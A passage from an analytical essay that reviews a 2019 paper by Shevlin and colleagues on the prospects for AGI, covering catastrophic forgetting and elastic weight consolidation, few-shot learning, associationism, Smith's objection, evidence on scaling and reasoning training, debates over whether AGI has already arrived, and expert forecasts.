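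One way to look for transfer in newer systems is to give them unfamiliar tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each move does and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve all of its games and frontier models scored under 1%. That result covers only the models available at launch and doesn't show how later ones perform.

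AlphaGo could not have attempted these games. A general-purpose model that solved them without practising on anything similar would be using abilities it acquired elsewhere, which is transfer in the essay's sense. But developers have known the format since March and can train on similar games, so a high score is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network stores everything it learns in the same set of connection strengths, or weights. Training on a second task changes weights that the first task depended on, so the network may abruptly lose the first skill. Engineers can avoid this by mixing examples of both tasks, but then they have to keep all the old data and train on it again.

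Shevlin and colleagues write that this problem "can be overcome by locking in important parameters". They are referring to elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, modelled on the way brains seem to protect connections that matter for an old skill. "Locking" is a little too strong, since the method works more like a set of springs. While the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

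L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ stands for all the weights, and θ_i is one of them. L_B(θ) is the network's error on the new task. θ*_A,i is the value that weight i had at the end of task A, so the squared bracket grows as the weight moves away from that value. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on task A would rise if the weight moved, and it sets how strongly the penalty resists changes to that weight. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

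Take a network with two weights, both equal to 1 after task A. The first matters a lot to task A (F = 2) and the second very little (F = 0.25). Task B needs the weights to add up to 4, so let its error be (θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², and let λ be 1. Many pairs of weights would solve task B, and the question is which one the network ends up with:

| Method | θ₁ | θ₂ | Error on B | Rise in error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
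| No protection | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Equal springs (stiffness 2) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.20 | 2.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Without protection, training on task B changes both weights equally and damages performance on task A. If both weights are held back equally, the network learns task B badly. Elastic weight consolidation keeps the weight that is important for task A almost unchanged, so the network learns task B mainly by changing the other weight. Real networks have many more weights than they need, so there is a good chance that a solution to the new task lies close to the old solution.

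Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits. They made new tasks by scrambling the pixels of every image in a fixed way, with a different scramble for each task. Earlier methods had worked for two scrambles at most. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned many in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly.

They then trained one agent on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. A score of 10 meant human level or better at all ten. Without protection, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With protection, it learned several, but it also had a module for recognising which game it was playing, a separate short-term memory for each game, and a small number of weights reserved for each game. The protection only took effect after the agent had seen 20 million frames of a game, so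 the learning was not quick.

The method also treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where two weights could safely change together. As tasks accumulate, more constraints act on the same weights and leave less room for new skills. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review of the field, calls the method promising but says that its wider applicability is unresolved. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments, in a paper with the same title as the original, and again found much less forgetting, though new tasks were learned slightly less efficiently. The method succeeds on this small problem, but that doesn't justify the essay's use of "overcome".

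### Learning from a few examples

Shevlin and colleagues also see progress in few-shot learning, such as sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few of each. They see promise in meta-learning, or "learning to learn", in which a researcher trains a network on thousands of small tasks, each with a handful of examples, rather than on one large task. In one common version, the network makes a few quick adjustments for each task, and the researcher then changes its starting weights so that those adjustments work better next time. The essay's reading list includes a paper in which Finn and colleagues (2017) used this approach to teach robots a new task from a single demonstration. The new task had to resemble the ones in training, and Shevlin and colleagues warn that such advances are narrow.

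Within a year, language models showed a much broader kind of few-shot learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's Brown and colleagues (2020) put examples of a task into GPT-3's prompt without changing its weights. On three-digit addition, the model got 34% of the sums right without examples and 80% with them. Training to predict text had apparently worked as meta-learning, though no one had designed it to. Web pages are full of lists, tables and worked exercises whose first entries show how the rest will go, so a network that predicts them well has to pick up patterns as it reads.

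This solves much of the problem that the essay describes, but the learning doesn't last. The examples affect the network's calculations only while they are in the prompt, and the model starts the next conversation with the same weights as before. Developers can have a model save notes and reread them later, which works well for facts and instructions. It works less well for a skill that takes long practice, because someone has to be able to write the skill down, and the notes take up limited space in the prompt.

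Developers have to change the weights to make the learning permanent, and this brings back the problem of forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions it had previously answered well. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training on all the weights, and by 71% after a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights. When they changed only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

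## Whether AGI needs new ideas, and when

Shevlin and colleagues think the decade after 2019 will probably be crucial in settling whether AGI needs major new conceptual leaps. They say that AGI without a human in the loop "might not be achievable in the near future", but that nothing rules it out in principle. They give no date or probability for AGI.

"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" forecasts that researchers will learn by about 2029 whether machines need conceptual leaps to become as flexible as animals. If bigger networks and adjustments to existing methods were enough, that would show the leaps were unnecessary. Ten years of failure would be weaker evidence, because the networks might still have been too small. Shevlin and colleagues allow for this, and say only that failure might be a reason to think that "nature is still concealing some of her best tricks".

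Shevlin, Vold, Crosby and Halina also expect AGI to become a realistic prospect only when researchers have made many separate advances and combined them in one system. This expectation has been a poor guide so far. Language models learned translation, arithmetic and few-shot learning together, from training on a single task, while the problem of forgetting is still unsolved.

### From association to scale

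The essay's optimistic view of how to reach AGI starts from David Hume's claim that all operations of the mind involve associations of ideas. Smoke, for example, makes us think of fire because we have seen the two together. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that association underlies all animal behaviour, and that an action becomes more likely when something good follows it. If a view like this is right, Shevlin and colleagues reason, then reinforcement learning, "AI's version of associative learning", might get most of the way to general intelligence, perhaps with only bigger networks and more computing power.

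The pairing of reinforcement learning with association has a real basis. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a rule that closely resembles psychologists' models of conditioning:

V(now) ← V(now) + α [r + V(next) − V(now)]

V is the reward that the learner expects from a situation onwards, r is the reward it has just received, and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1. It expects nothing at the start, and α is 0.5. After one run, the light has a value of 0.5 and the tone still has none. After two runs, the light is at 0.75 and the tone at 0.25, and after three they are at 0.875 and 0.5, as the expectation of food spreads back to the earliest signal.

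But reinforcement learning is the problem of learning from reward, and a machine can solve it in ways that don't resemble association. AlphaGo worked partly by searching through future positions. The language models that came after the essay gained most of their range of abilities from predicting text, without any reward. If that is association, it is closer to Hume's kind than to Thorndike's, because the network learns what tends to follow what.

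The step from "animals learn by association" to "scale is enough for AGI" is weaker. Even if animals learn only by association, each one starts life with senses and brain wiring shaped by evolution, and associationism doesn't settle whether more data could replace them. Scale might also work in machines even if animals think in some other way. Halina later argued that a powerful form of association could explain much of what looks like causal reasoning in birds. This makes the premise about animals more plausible, but it doesn't show that scale would be enough.

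### Smith's objection

The essay illustrates the pessimistic view with one sentence from Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith says that neither deep learning nor any third-wave proposal so far will lead to "genuine intelligence". The essay doesn't give his reason, which rests on a distinction between reckoning and judgment.

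Reckoning is calculation, which computers do extremely well. Judgment, for Smith, is dispassionate and deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and appropriate to the situation. It requires a thinker who knows that there is a world beyond its own representations and cares whether they are true of it. Smith borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's line that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". For example, a driver who finds that a bridge on her map has collapsed throws out the map, because she is committed to the actual river and road. A reckoning system may have a rule for updating maps, but on Smith's account it has no stake in whether the map is right.

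The essay defines AGI by the tasks a machine can solve, so a machine that could solve almost all human tasks would be AGI even if Smith still held that it was only reckoning. His objection therefore affects the forecast only if some human tasks require judgment. That may be so, in which case machines without judgment should keep failing at those tasks, and researchers could look for such failures.

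### People extended by AI

Shevlin and colleagues add that humans using machine learning may be part of the first "artificial" general intelligences. They draw on *AI Extenders* (2019), which Vold, one of the essay's co-authors, wrote with Hernández-Orallo. An extender is an external aid coupled so closely to a person's thinking that its benefit disappears when it is taken away. Pen and paper already extend memory in this way. Shevlin and colleagues imagine AI systems that direct our attention to things we would overlook, or help us anticipate our friends' feelings by modelling their goals.

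By the essay's definition, counting a person with an extender as AGI makes AGI too easy to reach. A person with a notebook can solve almost all the tasks humans can, but only because the person could do so without it, so the generality comes from the person. The quotation marks around "artificial" suggest that Shevlin and colleagues saw this problem. Extenders are better evidence about how far human abilities can be extended than about whether machines have general intelligence.

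### The debate in 2019

The essay appeared while researchers were debating how much structure to build into their machines. Six months earlier, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton had published a short post, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

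Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman had made the opposite case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), which the essay cites only when describing AlphaGo. They wanted machines to build causal models of the world, starting from something like an infant's understanding of objects and other people. In one of their examples, a deep learning system played the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still did far worse than people with two hours of practice.

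Sutton's examples are all narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether scale produces generality. Lake and colleagues showed that the networks of their day learned inefficiently, but they did not show that larger ones could not learn the same things. The essay's conclusion that it was "too early to tell" was a fair reading of this evidence.

It was also vaguer than it had to be, since other researchers were putting numbers on their expectations. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. For a nearly equivalent question, about the full automation of all occupations, it gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Both questions set a higher bar than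 the essay's AGI, which doesn't have to be cheap or better than people.

The contest that came out of the Kinds of Intelligence programme was as non-committal as the essay. Its announcement in Nature Machine Intelligence, *The Animal-AI Olympics* (2019), reports that "some argue that a radical change in approach is needed", but does not endorse that view. The Leverhulme Centre's page *Challenge Accepted* (2019) gives the aim as direct comparison between animals and AI. These texts suggest, though neither states, a policy of building the tests first, with animals as the benchmark, and using the results to decide between methods. This stance was not wholly neutral, because tests of food-finding in an arena directed attention to agents that move, while systems that wrote text dominated the next few years.

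### The record on scaling

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that bear directly on the essay's question. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn only to predict. The measure is log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it, one looks up the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. Lower is better. Converting the averages back into probabilities makes them easier to read:

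| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

A chatbot from 2022 and a machine that does research mathematics are only about ten percentage points apart on the scale. No one could have predicted from the scale alone at what score a machine would be able to do research mathematics.

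The evaluation organisation METR analysed 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This is good evidence that prediction has not reached a limit. It is weaker evidence that the essay's "bigger networks with more compute" caused the speed-up, because under standard scaling laws each further drop requires more computing power than the last, so growth in size alone would not normally produce a sudden acceleration.

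A pseudonymous critic, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The test text is also limited to OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there is little of it and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison.

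Better data may matter more than size or clever design, and cleaner, better-chosen text is not well described as either "more compute" or a "conceptual leap". In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer datasets cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and the newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny by commercial standards and the tests fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for frontier models.

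### Is reasoning training a new idea?

The same OpenAI figures are hard to explain by scale alone. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but hardly better at prediction. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

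Roughly, reasoning training gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out long working and then an answer, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. Over many problems, the model learns habits such as breaking a question into parts and going back over mistakes. With tools, the working can also include running code or searching for documents, and the results feed into what the model writes next.

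The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 159 in March 2026. The index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, about a year later, as one would expect if each company sped up when it seriously adopted the training used for reasoning models.

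In Epoch AI's own checks, progress sped up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setting. If so, some of the gains are specific to what developers chose to train, the same complaint Shevlin and colleagues made about the benchmarks of 2019.

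Results on Bugaud's rodent tasks weakly suggest the same thing. Within one family of open models, the success rate rose from 51.5% at 3 billion parameters to 68.0% at 7 billion, but larger models did no better, and the one with 72 billion scored 58.5%. Frontier models did much better, which Bugaud attributes to their later training as well as their scale. The two effects are hard to separate because nobody outside the companies knows how large those models are.

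Reasoning training arguably counts as a new idea. It produced a large jump in capability without improving prediction, and it lets a network use its own writing as working memory, so it can do more computation on harder problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasises that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

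The argument for what the essay calls "tweaking existing models" is stronger. Neural networks, reinforcement learning and automatic checking all existed in 2019. The original AlphaGo had already learned to imitate human moves and then improved through reward, which is broadly the same method. Pachocki takes a similar view of the whole field, writing that its methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. None of this looks like the "bold new paradigms drawn from neuroscience" that Shevlin and colleagues saw as the alternative.

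Existing methods have gone much further than the essay's pessimist would have expected, through many modest ideas as well as more computing power. For what the essay cared about, above all flexible physical behaviour and lasting skills, the question is still open with three years of the decade left.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think this debate is out of date because AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They define AGI much as the essay does, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they compare machines with individual people, none of whom can do everything.

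In a University of California account of the argument, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues held that frontier models had reached the first two. Shevlin and colleagues would give the first tier little weight, since they had already rejected the Turing test. The second is harder for them to dismiss, because a single system does well in many fields.

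Chen and colleagues reply to the objection that language models have no body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story answers that the alien might be intelligent without being AGI, if AGI means doing what humans can do. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right outputs without any intelligence, so how a system gets its answers matters too.

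The look-up table is a good objection to judging by behaviour alone, and the essay's requirement of shared cognitive resources would exclude it. The objection is much less persuasive against language models, which solve problems that nobody has written down. Story's point is more serious. The essay defines AGI in terms of "almost all tasks" and leaves out the word "cognitive", so a machine that fails at most household chores does not qualify as AGI, even if it has general intelligence in the essay's other sense. *Turing cycles* (2026) accuses Chen and colleagues of slipping between general intelligence and AGI, and the essay makes it easy to do the same.

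Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reached the opposite verdict by adapting tests from human psychology. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and give up to 10 points for each of ten abilities:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
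| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result, and they fit what the study of forgetting would predict. Even this sceptical test is easier than the essay's definition in one respect, because it deliberately leaves out motor skills.

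The total score is less informative than the profile of scores across abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight, because a system that retained nothing could make up the points elsewhere. With full marks on the other nine abilities, it would score 90. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes keeping the profile and comparing a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. This is close to the "intelligence profiles" that Shevlin and colleagues wanted, but with humans in place of animals. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so its score of 57 does not describe the models of December 2026.

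### Current forecasts and the authors' later views

Experts' forecasts have moved earlier. When Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the forecast date by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a February 2026 entry in the organisation's *Notes*, describes a model with eight parameters that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Such automation might bring AGI soon afterwards, but it would not be AGI by the essay's definition, since a machine can improve other machines without being able to cook or care for a patient.

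In a 2021 paper, *General Intelligence: an Ecumenical Heuristic for Artificial Consciousness Research?*, Shevlin proposed using general intelligence as a rough guide to which machines are most likely to be conscious. He described it as robust, flexible and integrated thought and behaviour. The 2019 essay had only implied integration, through the phrase "core suite". The link to consciousness also gives the question of AGI a moral side, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer.

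Shevlin's post at Google DeepMind includes work on "AGI readiness", according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* (2026). His curriculum vitae describes it as work on the long-run social and ethical questions that advanced AI raises. Both descriptions imply that AGI is worth preparing for, but neither gives a date for it or indicates whether he now thinks it needs new ideas.
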